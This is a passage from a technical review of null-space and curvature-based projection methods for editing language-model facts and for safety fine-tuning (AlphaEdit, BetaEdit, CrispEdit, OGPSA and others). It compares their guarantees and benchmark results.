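Fang and colleagues tested sequential edits, in which each batch starts from the model the previous batch produced. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to substitute for true ones. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects on which the model still assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one.

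| Model | Efficacy, MEMIT | Efficacy, AlphaEdit | Specificity before editing | Specificity, MEMIT | Specificity, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 98.9% | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 98.6% | 99.8% | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |

Llama-3-8B also kept its scores on six tests of general language ability after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while the scores of models edited by other methods fell towards zero. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran the 2,000-edit experiments and obtained nearly the same efficacy and specificity.

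AlphaEdit was clearly better than MEMIT on these measures, but specificity on Llama-3-8B still fell by more than 21 points. The 100,000 sampled keys usually span the layer's whole input space, so an exact projector would have protected every possible key, including the ones in these prompts. The drop is therefore hard to attribute to the related facts being missing from K₀.

### A null space that contains only zero

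That projector would also have made editing impossible. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 dimensions, and 100,000 varied keys very likely span all of them. With full rank, the exact null space contains only the zero vector, so P is the zero matrix and every projected update is zero.

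AlphaEdit avoids this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give a cutoff of 0.01 in a footnote, and Liu and colleagues say the usual value is 0.02.

For example, the protected keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) point in slightly different directions, so they span the plane and the exact null space contains only zero. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ are about 2.005 and 0.005. With a cutoff of 0.02, the second counts as zero, so the projector allows updates along its eigenvector, roughly (−0.05, 1). An update of length 1 in that direction changes the layer's output by about 0.05 on each key, and an update of length 20 changes it by about 1.

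In general, if every direction that P keeps has an eigenvalue below a threshold τ, then

‖ΔPK₀‖ ≤ √τ · ‖ΔP‖.

For τ = 0.02, the combined change over all protected keys is at most 0.14 times the size of the update. If the software averages K₀K₀ᵀ over the keys instead of summing, the bound applies to the root-mean-square change per key. Because of the threshold, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the update, whereas an exact null space would give a guarantee for updates of any size. The bound covers only the layer's own output, and later layers could amplify a small change there, as with GPM.

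### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues measured the change in the protected outputs, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, which they call knowledge leakage, over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew as the edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's. MEMIT uses no projection, but its objective penalises leakage directly. AlphaEdit omits that penalty because an exact projector would make it unnecessary. Its projector is only approximate, however, and in the directions it still allows, only the general penalty on update size limits leakage.

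The proposed repair, BetaEdit, restores the penalty on ‖(W + ΔP)K₀ − V₀‖² while keeping the projector. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits that succeeded. All three methods penalised changes to earlier edits.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
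| LLaMA3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

Two of the three models still worked after 5,000 edits with MEMIT but not after 5,000 with AlphaEdit, so projection alone can leave a model worse off than a plain penalty. On LLaMA3-8B, removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced edit success to zero by 5,000 edits, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59 to 10. Neither change made much difference on GPT-J.

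BetaEdit still damages the model's recall of other facts. LLaMA3-8B answered 21.8% of unrelated prompts correctly before editing and 10.2% after 10,000 edits. BetaEdit's success also depends on the edits concerning different subjects. The method normally reads the key at the subject's last token. When Liu and colleagues read it at the end of the prompt instead, where many prompts share a word such as "is", success on LLaMA3-8B after 300 edits dropped from 96.8% to 54.7%, and by 2,000 edits the model had broken down. They expect similar trouble when several edits concern one subject or when prompts are long and don't fit the subject–relation–object pattern.

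### Updating the projector after every edit

*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had already tried updating the projector P after each batch of edits. It finds the main directions in the part of the new keys that P still lets through and removes them from P, so that later edits avoid changing the facts that earlier edits inserted. Lyu and colleagues prove that the updated projector removes all earlier keys exactly if the method never discards a direction for being too small, and they bound the error when it does.

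EvoEdit's proof starts from an exact projector for K₀, built with a formula that requires the protected keys to be linearly independent. In Llama-3-8B, 100,000 keys can't be linearly independent because they have only 14,336 dimensions. In practice, EvoEdit starts from a thresholded projector like AlphaEdit's, so the near-exact protection covers the edited facts but not the original knowledge. This protection also leaves fewer dimensions for later edits, since 10,000 independent keys would remove 10,000 of the 14,336.

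Lyu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. EvoEdit reached an efficacy of 98.3%, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. In another run, accuracy on the first 100 edits had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and by 2% with EvoEdit by the 2,000th edit.

Suresh and Hariharan also continued AlphaEdit to 10,000 edits. On Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 99% after 2,000 edits, 49% after 5,000 and 69% after 10,000. Both studies found efficacy between 65% and 70% at the end, where Liu and colleagues found zero. The difference probably comes largely from the measure. Efficacy in the first two studies depends only on which of two answers is more probable, so a model that has broken down can score about 50% by chance. Liu and colleagues required the new object to be the model's top choice, and they also made the edits one at a time. The chance level also makes some of the other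 figures hard to interpret. For example, GPT-J's efficacy fell to 48% after 5,000 edits and returned to 98% after 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real.

They also found failures within the first 2,000 edits on newer architectures. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy reached only 45% and specificity fell from 86% to 55%. They suggest that a normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward block invalidates the null-space argument. That step could well interfere with calculating the new values, but it can't undo the preservation result, because an output that the edit leaves unchanged is still unchanged after normalisation.

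### Switching the projector off

If the threshold leaves most directions open, the projector may barely change the update. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the projector AlphaEdit computes for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was almost equal to the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged, because only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. They then ran AlphaEdit with and without the projector at a range of regularisation strengths λ, where λ multiplies the penalty ‖ΔP‖². Across most of the range, the two versions had nearly the same efficacy, specificity and success on reworded prompts.

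Changing λ had a much larger effect. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At λ = 0.001 and above, they stayed bounded. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit preserves other behaviour mainly by limiting the size of its updates.

Regularisation has to be strong enough to stop the updates from growing out of control, but above that point its exact strength matters little. Between λ = 0.001 and λ = 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama-3-8B, 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B.

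This fits the leakage bound. When the projector blocks only a few directions, the change in the protected outputs depends mostly on the total size of the update, which regularisation controls. Liu and colleagues prove that the penalty on disturbing earlier edits also reduces this size, assuming that the edits don't pull against one another. In one of their tests on LLaMA3-8B, edit success after 2,000 edits was 95.6% with this penalty and zero without it.

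Yang and colleagues' own tables suggest that the projector contributes something. FisherEdit, their replacement for AlphaEdit, has no projector and penalises each weight's change according to its importance. In one ablation, they set every importance score to one, which leaves AlphaEdit's objective without its projector. They compare the methods on Llama-3-8B after about 1,000 edits, all at λ = 0.001.

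| Method | Efficacy | Success on reworded prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| The same objective without the projector | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |

If the runs are otherwise comparable, the projector adds 2.7 points of specificity, well outside the variation between random seeds (a standard deviation of 0.3 points for AlphaEdit). The projector therefore seems to have a small effect on the measure it should affect most, and most of the good result would have appeared without it.

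A high preservation score after a projected edit is weak evidence that the projection works. Testing this requires repeating the edit without the projection at the same regularisation strength. Yang and colleagues did this for runs of about 1,000 edits, which is fewer than the number at which Liu and colleagues saw collapses, so the projection's effect could be larger or smaller in longer runs.

Lowering the threshold makes the projector block more directions. When Yang and colleagues tried this, specificity rose, but efficacy and success on reworded prompts fell sharply. The blocked directions carried information needed for both the old facts and the new ones. No threshold gave exact protection as well as successful edits.

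FisherEdit scores each weight's importance using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight alters the model's output probabilities. Yang and colleagues estimate it from squared gradients on 1,000 MMLU questions. Averaged over the three scores, FisherEdit beat AlphaEdit at its default strength by 1.1 points on Llama-3-8B, 2.4 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 on Olmo-3-7B. On Llama-3-8B, replacing the top 1% of importance scores with the median lowered specificity by 1.7 points, so some of the gain came from a small group of weights. The method uses a second-order approximation that ignores interactions between weights, so it does not guarantee exact preservation.

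### The text behind K₀

Even an exact projector for a smaller K₀ would protect only the keys in K₀ and their linear combinations. The usual K₀ comes from facts in Wikipedia, and an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ measures how strongly that text activates a direction. A direction that the model uses mainly for writing code or refusing dangerous requests may have a small eigenvalue because Wikipedia rarely activates it, and AlphaEdit would then let an edit change the layer's response to that direction.

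Suresh and Hariharan tested refusals with XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's score held steady for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Its reading comprehension collapsed over the same stretch, from an F1 score above 0.8 to below 0.1, so the model was probably breaking down in general rather than just losing its refusals. The experiment can't show whether a K₀ that included refusals would have protected them for longer.

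Fang and colleagues suggest that null-space projection could one day improve a model's safety without harming its other abilities. K₀ would then need to contain keys from text that uses those abilities, and each new kind of text would leave fewer directions in which the safety edit could change the weights.

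## CrispEdit: projecting away from curvature instead of gradients

AlphaEdit protects a layer's response to certain inputs, whether or not later layers make much use of it. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) protects the model's predictions instead. It estimates how sharply a loss on protected text curves in each direction of weight space, and lets the edit move the weights only in directions where that loss is nearly flat.

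### Why the loss gradient is not enough

After training, the gradient of the protected loss is close to zero, because training stops when small steps no longer lower the loss. Projecting out this gradient would be simpler than projecting away from curvature, but the gradient no longer shows which directions would raise the loss.

Suppose the network with two weights, a and b, was trained to make their product 1, with the loss ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the loss gradient is zero, so projecting it out leaves any proposed update unchanged. But the loss has a curvature of 2 along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1). Removing the curved direction from the update (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), the same step as projecting out the output gradient.

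That step raises the loss to 0.031, although the quadratic approximation predicts no rise. Increasing a by 0.5 while keeping b fixed would raise the loss to 0.125.

### The constraint

Ikram and colleagues minimise the loss on the edit, subject to a limit ε on how much the model may change on a protected set. They don't add a penalty to the edit loss because the protected set is usually far larger than the set of edits, so training on both would take a lot of compute.

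The Hessian estimate of forgetting, ½ΔᵀHΔ, assumes that the protected loss is at a minimum. But developers rarely train language models all the way to a minimum, and the protected text is only a stand-in for the pretraining data. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure change with a Bregman divergence:

D = ℓ(new outputs) − ℓ(old outputs) − ∇ℓ(old outputs)·(new outputs − old outputs),

where ℓ is the loss on one example as a function of the network's outputs. The last term removes the first-order change, so D has zero gradient at the starting weights wherever training stopped. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, a follow-up method, use the version for language models, where D is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. It measures whether the predictions changed, regardless of whether they were right.

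To second order, the average divergence is ½ΔᵀGΔ, with

G = E[JᵀH_out J].

J is the Jacobian for one example, H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and E is the average over the protected set. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which Lanzillotta and colleagues also used to approximate the Hessian. For the Bregman divergence, G is the exact Hessian at the starting weights, but the quadratic approximation still gets worse as the weights move away from them.

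CrispEdit sorts the eigenvalues of G from largest to smallest and blocks the leading directions until they account for a fraction γ of the total, called the energy threshold. At γ = 0.9, the unblocked directions still account for a tenth of the total curvature, so a long enough update can damage other behaviours. The tolerance ε doesn't appear in the algorithm, which restricts only the update's direction. The learning rate and stopping rule determine its length.

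### Estimating the curvature of a large model

One of the matrices that CrispEdit edits in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million weights, so its part of G would have more than 3 quadrillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces that part with two much smaller matrices, A and S. A is the average of aaᵀ over the layer's inputs a, and S is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a prediction with respect to the layer's outputs. Each pair of an eigenvector of A and an eigenvector of S gives a direction in the layer's weights, and the estimated curvature in that direction is the product of their eigenvalues. CrispEdit rotates the edit's gradient into these directions, sets the high-curvature components to zero and rotates it back.

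*Moir* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit's matrix K₀K₀ᵀ is an estimate of A. AlphaEdit therefore does not use S, and it blocks every direction that the protected text activates strongly. CrispEdit can leave such a direction open if it feeds into layer outputs that hardly affect the predictions. For example, an input eigenvalue of 10 paired with an output eigenvalue of 0.0001 gives a curvature of only 0.001.

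K-FAC treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as independent, and it ignores interactions between layers. With five edited layers, those interactions could make the true quadratic term up to five times the sum of the separate layers' terms. K-FAC also treats the tokens in a text as independent. Ikram and colleagues suspect that this last assumption explains a failure in the sequential version of CrispEdit, which adds the curvature of earlier edits to the protected statistics. When they computed that curvature from the answers without the questions, edit success was 12% instead of 71%, even though they used more tokens.

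### A network small enough for exact curvature

Ikram and colleagues tested the approximations on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough to compute the Hessian. They trained it to 99% accuracy on MNIST digits, then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, while projecting out the directions in which the MNIST loss curved most. They compared projections based on the exact Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, K-FAC and a refined K-FAC against one based only on layer inputs, and varied γ from about 0.2 to 0.9999999.

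The exact Hessian gave a good trade-off between the two tasks. The Gauss–Newton matrix came close to it, and both versions of K-FAC did reasonably well. The layer-input projection did clearly worse. In this experiment, Ikram and colleagues recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. For language models, the standard version of CrispEdit computes the projection once, before the edit, so it can become outdated as the weights change.

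### Three thousand edits to Llama-3-8B

For the main experiment, Ikram and colleagues estimated curvature from Wikipedia text and fine-tuned five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 facts at a time. The edited model generated its answers freely, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. They also ran five tests of general ability, with 200 questions each. The table reports general ability as the unweighted average of the five scores.

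| Method | Edits correct, ZsRE | General ability | Edits correct, CounterFact | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 64.2 | 1.2% | 64.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 51.2 | 12.3% | 39.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 46.5 | 74.9% | 40.0 |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5% | 64.1 | 61.1% | 62.4 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 63.8 | 79.4% | 63.4 |

On a third dataset, WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit's average hardly changed. The mean loss over the three datasets was about half a point, which supports the paper's claim of a loss below 1%. But that mean offsets losses against gains. Scores on ARC-Challenge, the science questions, fell by 3 to 4 points on every dataset, while scores on the mathematics test rose. With 200 questions, changes of this size could be noise.

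Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer without projection preserved general ability about as well as CrispEdit did, but fewer edits succeeded. Varying the amount of protected text better tests what the projection contributes. On ZsRE at γ = 0.9, average ability was 53.7 when CrispEdit estimated curvature from 10 samples and 63.3 with 50. The projection therefore seems to matter much more here than in AlphaEdit.

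The threshold γ trades off general ability against edit success. On CounterFact, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced general ability to 52.8, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced edit success from 79% to 52%.

However, specificity on CounterFact, which measures whether facts about related subjects are preserved, fell from 89.4% to 55.2% with CrispEdit and to 69.1% with AlphaEdit. On a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, average general ability fell by 6.7 points after the ZsRE edits and by about 4 points after the edits from each of the other datasets. The loss of less than 1% therefore applies to Llama-3-8B on broad tests, and doesn't extend to facts close to the edited ones.

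### Unlearning

The February 2026 version of *CrispEdit* lists removing harmful outputs as future work. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning extends the claim of less than 1% degradation to "safety unlearning tasks", but doesn't name those tasks or give separate figures for each.

Xiao and colleagues ran CrispEdit on two unlearning benchmarks that test the removal of knowledge, though not of harmful behaviour. In TOFU, a model has to forget facts about fictional authors while keeping the rest of what it knows. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it had to forget 10% of the authors:

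| Model | Probability of the answers to forget | Utility on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.2% | 62.7 |
| Retrained without those authors | 10.6% | 64.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.4% | 38.9 |
| CrispEdit | 16.9% | 42.0 |
| CurvDelta | 6.5% | 63.2 |

CrispEdit did better when the model had to forget only 5% of the authors, with utility falling to 59.3. On MUSE, where a model has to forget text from books, CrispEdit reduced the score for retained knowledge from 69.1 to 53.8. CurvDelta's score was only slightly higher, at 55.8. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but they show that CrispEdit's good preservation on factual edits doesn't carry over to every task.

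One likely cause is the optimiser. CrispEdit projects the gradient before Adam rescales it, and the rescaling can move the update back into blocked directions. CurvDelta instead projects the total weight change, so the final update stays in the allowed subspace regardless of the optimiser. To isolate this difference, Xiao and colleagues applied CurvDelta's projectors to the gradients before each Adam step. Utility and the quality of forgetting were both worse than with CurvDelta at every learning rate they tried.

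### What Proposition 1 establishes

Ikram and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit is a more restrictive special case of their method. Their Proposition 1 shows that, for a single layer, every update in the null space of the layer's inputs also lies in the null space of G. Such an update maps every protected input of that layer to zero, so the network's outputs on the protected examples don't change. Therefore JΔ = 0 for every protected example, and ΔᵀGΔ = 0.

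The proposition is correct, but it applies to exact null spaces, and neither method uses one. AlphaEdit's exact null space usually contains only zero, and its thresholded version can block very little. Once both methods use thresholds, AlphaEdit's allowed directions need not lie inside CrispEdit's. Ikram and colleagues note that AlphaEdit needs such a loose threshold that its null space becomes a poor approximation. The proposition therefore can't explain why CrispEdit did better in the experiments.

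### The cost of the extra directions

The larger null space gives a weaker guarantee. AlphaEdit's exact null space would preserve a layer's outputs at any step size, but an update in the null space of G preserves the network's outputs on the protected inputs only to first order. With cross-entropy, the update may also shift all of an example's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

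The difference matters for a ReLU unit that is off for every protected input. Small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on those inputs, so G does not constrain those weights. But if the unit's pre-activation on a protected input is −0.1 and an edit raises it by 0.5, the unit turns on and passes 0.4 to the next layer. AlphaEdit with an exact null space would have prevented this change.

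For a smooth network, projecting onto an exact null space of G would still protect well against small updates, because the predictions would change in proportion to ‖Δ‖² and the KL divergence in proportion to ‖Δ‖⁴. An energy threshold leaves some curvature in the allowed directions, so the second- and third-order terms return to the KL divergence.

The quadratic approximation is also poor for confident predictions. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 99%, H_out is close to zero, so G gives little weight to changes in the scores. An edit that undoes this confidence by moving the probability to 50% has a predicted KL divergence of about 0.10, but the true value is 0.64.

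### A lower bound on forgetting

Blocking most of the sensitive directions still leaves some that can do harm. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, proves a lower bound on that harm. For a set of allowed directions, let r be the largest root-mean-square change in the old outputs that an update of length one can cause, to first order. If r is above zero, then for any small length ρ there is an allowed update of that length with

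rise in the old loss ≥ (μ/2)·r²ρ² − Cρ³.

The constant C covers the higher-order terms. The proof assumes that the gradient of the old loss is zero, and that every allowed direction that changes the outputs also has curvature. The second assumption requires ΔᵀHΔ to be at least μ times the mean squared first-order change in the outputs, for some μ above zero. With cross-entropy, it fails for an update that shifts all the scores equally, because the outputs change but the loss doesn't. If the model is very confident, μ can be tiny.

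The bound is informative only when ρ is below μr²/(2C), since the right-hand side is negative beyond that length. It also describes the worst allowed direction, and a particular edit may not move in that direction.

Cosentino proves a matching upper bound of (h/2)·r²ρ² plus higher-order terms, where h is the largest eigenvalue of H_out across the old examples. For cross-entropy, h is at most one half. The proof also assumes that H equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. The full Hessian has another term, which comes from the curvature of the network's outputs and is weighted by the remaining errors. On an MNIST network, Cosentino measured curvature along 1,890 directions. In ordinary directions, the Gauss–Newton term typically accounted for only 0.3% of the total. CrispEdit's divergence excludes the output-curvature term at second order, so an edit can change the protected loss while leaving the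 divergence almost unchanged.

Reducing r seems to help in practice. PLATE uses only the pretrained weights, and no old data, to estimate which input directions matter, and it keeps updates out of them. In an MNIST experiment, choosing the allowed directions at random or from the most important ones instead increased forgetting from 0.2% to between 1.5% and 2.4%, with the same number of trainable weights.

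### From a curvature estimate to a certificate

Xiao and colleagues come closest to a numerical guarantee. For each layer, let κ be the highest estimated curvature among the directions the projection still allows. If the quadratic approximation and K-FAC were both exact, the average KL divergence on the protected set would be at most the sum of ½κ‖ΔW‖² over the edited layers. On TOFU, their K-FAC prediction was smaller than the divergence they measured, although both rose with the learning rate and fell as γ increased. The prediction can therefore help an editor choose settings, but it isn't a safe upper limit.

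A certificate would need proved limits on what the estimate leaves out. For an update that stays in the allowed subspace,

average KL divergence ≤ ½(κ + e)‖Δ‖² + (M/6)‖Δ‖³,

where κ is now the largest value for any layer. The number e limits how far the true curvature can exceed the K-FAC estimate, including interactions between layers. M limits the third derivative of the divergence along the whole path of the edit. Neither Ikram nor Xiao and their colleagues bound e or M. Even with both, the result would cover only the average over the protected inputs.

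*Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) describes an unlearning method that uses a K-FAC approximation of the curvature to propose an update, checks the update on the actual model, and rebuilds the approximation at the new weights before proposing another. The check accounts for every higher-order term, but only on the inputs that the editor tests.

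## OGPSA: safety training that protects general abilities

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but it often makes the model worse at other tasks, an effect known as the alignment tax. Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) tries to reduce this effect by removing from each safety update the part that would, to first order, change the average loss on small sets of general examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. This training is closer to a safety patch than the edits made by AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, because it changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests, while they mainly change individual facts.

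### The update rule

OGPSA uses two reference sets: 200 examples from UltraFeedback, for helpfulness, and 200 from HaluEval, for truthfulness. It computes the gradient of the average loss on each set, then uses Gram–Schmidt to turn the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. From each safety gradient g it subtracts the component in their span:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg).

Every K steps, it recomputes the reference gradients at the current weights.

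The safety data are 10,000 examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce these refusals, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer each one to an unsafe answer. Sun and colleagues set K to 30 for SFT and 5 for DPO. At their batch size of 128, SFT takes about 235 steps and DPO about 78.

Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions perpendicular to the reference gradients, −g̃ lowers the safety loss fastest. Any allowed direction has the same inner product with g as with g̃, and for a given length that product is most negative when the direction is opposite to g̃. The proposition doesn't bound how much the reference losses change over an actual training step. They call it a local statement, not a guarantee that general abilities survive.

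### An average loss and two directions

Orthogonal gradient descent stores a gradient for each protected output, but OGPSA stores one for each dataset. If ℓ₁ to ℓ₂₀₀ are the losses on the examples in one reference set, an update Δ has to satisfy only

∇ℓ₁·Δ + ∇ℓ₂·Δ + … + ∇ℓ₂₀₀·Δ = 0.

A step that raises the loss by 0.1 on half the examples and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half meets this condition. Even if every example's loss stayed the same, the outputs could still change. In SFT, the loss depends only on the probability of the reference answer, so the probabilities of other answers can change. In DPO, each reference example is a pair of answers. The loss depends on how much more the model favours the better answer than it did before training, so both answers could become far less likely without changing the loss.

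Two directions are also very few among about 7 billion. Projection would remove less than a billionth of a random update's squared length, leaving it almost unchanged. Refreshing the subspace gives about 24 subspaces over SFT and DPO together, or at most 48 directions, but each step avoids only two of them. OGPSA can therefore help only if the safety gradients overlap with the reference gradients much more than they would by chance, and if the two reference gradients represent abilities well beyond the 400 examples. Sun and colleagues leave diagnosing the conflict between gradients to future work.

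### Results on Qwen and Llama

The table shows the scores before safety training and after SFT followed by DPO, with and without projection. The first four rows measure safety, and higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Qwen, before | No projection | OGPSA | Llama, before | No projection | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (refusing harmful requests) | 65.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 | 88.50 | 87.00 | 91.50 |
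| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 |
| Stereotype (refusing biased requests) | 96.74 | 99.62 | 100.00 | 89.85 | 72.61 | 88.12 |
| StrongReject (resisting jailbreaks) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 34.18 | 30.98 | 31.31 | 22.90 | 26.94 | 27.95 |
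| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| HHH (choosing the better answer) | 88.77 | 88.36 | 88.98 | 86.61 | 84.53 | 84.98 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly altered text) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |

On Qwen, projection prevented nearly all of the 12-point loss in instruction following, but MMLU was 1.5 points lower with projection than without it. On Llama, it prevented 60% of the loss in instruction following. The Llama model trained with OGPSA also refused far fewer toxic WildChat requests, so weaker safety training may account for some of the preserved ability. This doesn't explain the Qwen result, because Qwen's safety scores were similar with and without projection.

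With DPO alone on Qwen, projection even improved safety. It raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6 and cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 54% to 24%. The proposition doesn't explain this improvement, because the projected gradient can't lower the safety loss faster than the full gradient when both take small plain gradient steps at the same learning rate.

Sun and colleagues summarise the ten tests as an average gain, the mean of the relative changes from the original scores. OGPSA raised it from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama. Tests with low starting scores dominate this average. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement on Qwen. On Llama it accounts for more than the whole improvement, because the other nine tests together lowered the average by about 2.5 points. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average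 alongside the individual scores.

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). If the scores are percentages of correct answers, Qwen answered about 144 questions correctly before training, 23 after training without projection and 131 after training with it. The gap between 23 and 131 is too large to be sampling error on the test. However, SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and safety training teaches models to refuse, so Qwen may have declined questions that it could still have answered. Sun and colleagues don't report how many questions each model attempted, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop came from forgetting and how much from refusing.

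Llama's score rose from about 82 correct answers before training to 142 after training with OGPSA. Preserving the original behaviour would have kept the score at about 82, so projection must have changed something else too.

### How often to refresh the subspace

Sun and colleagues varied the refresh interval for DPO on Qwen:

| Subspace | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | HHH | StrongReject | Stereotype |
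|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 | 86.28 | 63.60 | 98.47 |
| Never refreshed | 1.50 | 74.93 | 60.81 | 88.98 | 65.07 | 98.66 |
| Refreshed every 10 steps | 2.91 | 72.93 | 61.92 | 90.68 | 65.04 | 97.51 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 | 90.68 | 72.64 | 99.23 |
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 72.36 | 59.89 | 90.68 | 80.59 | 99.81 |

On SimpleQA, a subspace computed once gave no protection, and more frequent refreshes gave higher scores. The remainder bound would suggest this order. For plain projected steps of total length L, with R equal intervals between refreshes, it limits the change in each reference loss to βL²/(2R), where β now limits how fast that loss's gradient changes. Over 78 steps, R is 1 without refreshing, 8 when K is 10, 16 when K is 5 and 39 when K is 2.

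MMLU scores showed the opposite trend, since they were highest when the subspace was never refreshed and fell with each shorter interval. IFEval scores followed neither trend and were lowest with the most frequent refreshes. The bound covers only the two reference losses, and these results show that keeping those losses steadier does not necessarily help every other ability. Sun and colleagues report benchmark scores but not the reference losses before and after training, which would have tested the bound directly.

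SFT on Qwen showed a similar split. The SimpleQA score was 0.79 without projection and 1.02 with a subspace that was never refreshed. With refreshes every 30, 15 and 5 steps, it was 3.61, 3.56 and 3.68 respectively. MMLU again fell as refreshes became more frequent, from 73.29 with no refresh to 71.36 with one every 5 steps. IFEval was best with a refresh every 15 steps.

The first subspace did not stay useful, even at a learning rate of 0.000001. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so with the decaying schedule a weight could move about 0.00004 over the DPO run. If all 7 billion weights moved that far, the total update would have a length of about 3.

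Refreshing the subspace may also help because OGPSA draws a new batch of reference examples each time, whereas a frozen subspace relies on a single batch. Sampling error is probably not the main problem, because 50 reference examples protected SimpleQA as well as 200 did. An experiment that drew new examples but always computed their gradients at the original weights could separate the effect of new examples from the effect of changing weights.

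In some methods, however, refreshing weakens protection. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) keeps updates out of the leading singular directions of each weight matrix. Recomputing those directions every ten steps helped the model learn the new task but lowered its scores on earlier abilities by roughly 3 to 5 points on average. The directions computed from the original model protect its structure directly, and each refresh can allow updates in directions that were previously blocked.

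### Projecting before Adam

The proposition describes a plain gradient step, but the training commands in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' code repository, *OGPSA*, use AdamW, a variant of Adam. If the code projects the gradient before the optimizer step, as the paper's algorithm does, the actual step may not be perpendicular to the reference gradients. Adam also averages gradients over roughly the last ten steps, so if the subspace is refreshed every five steps, the average combines gradients projected with different subspaces.

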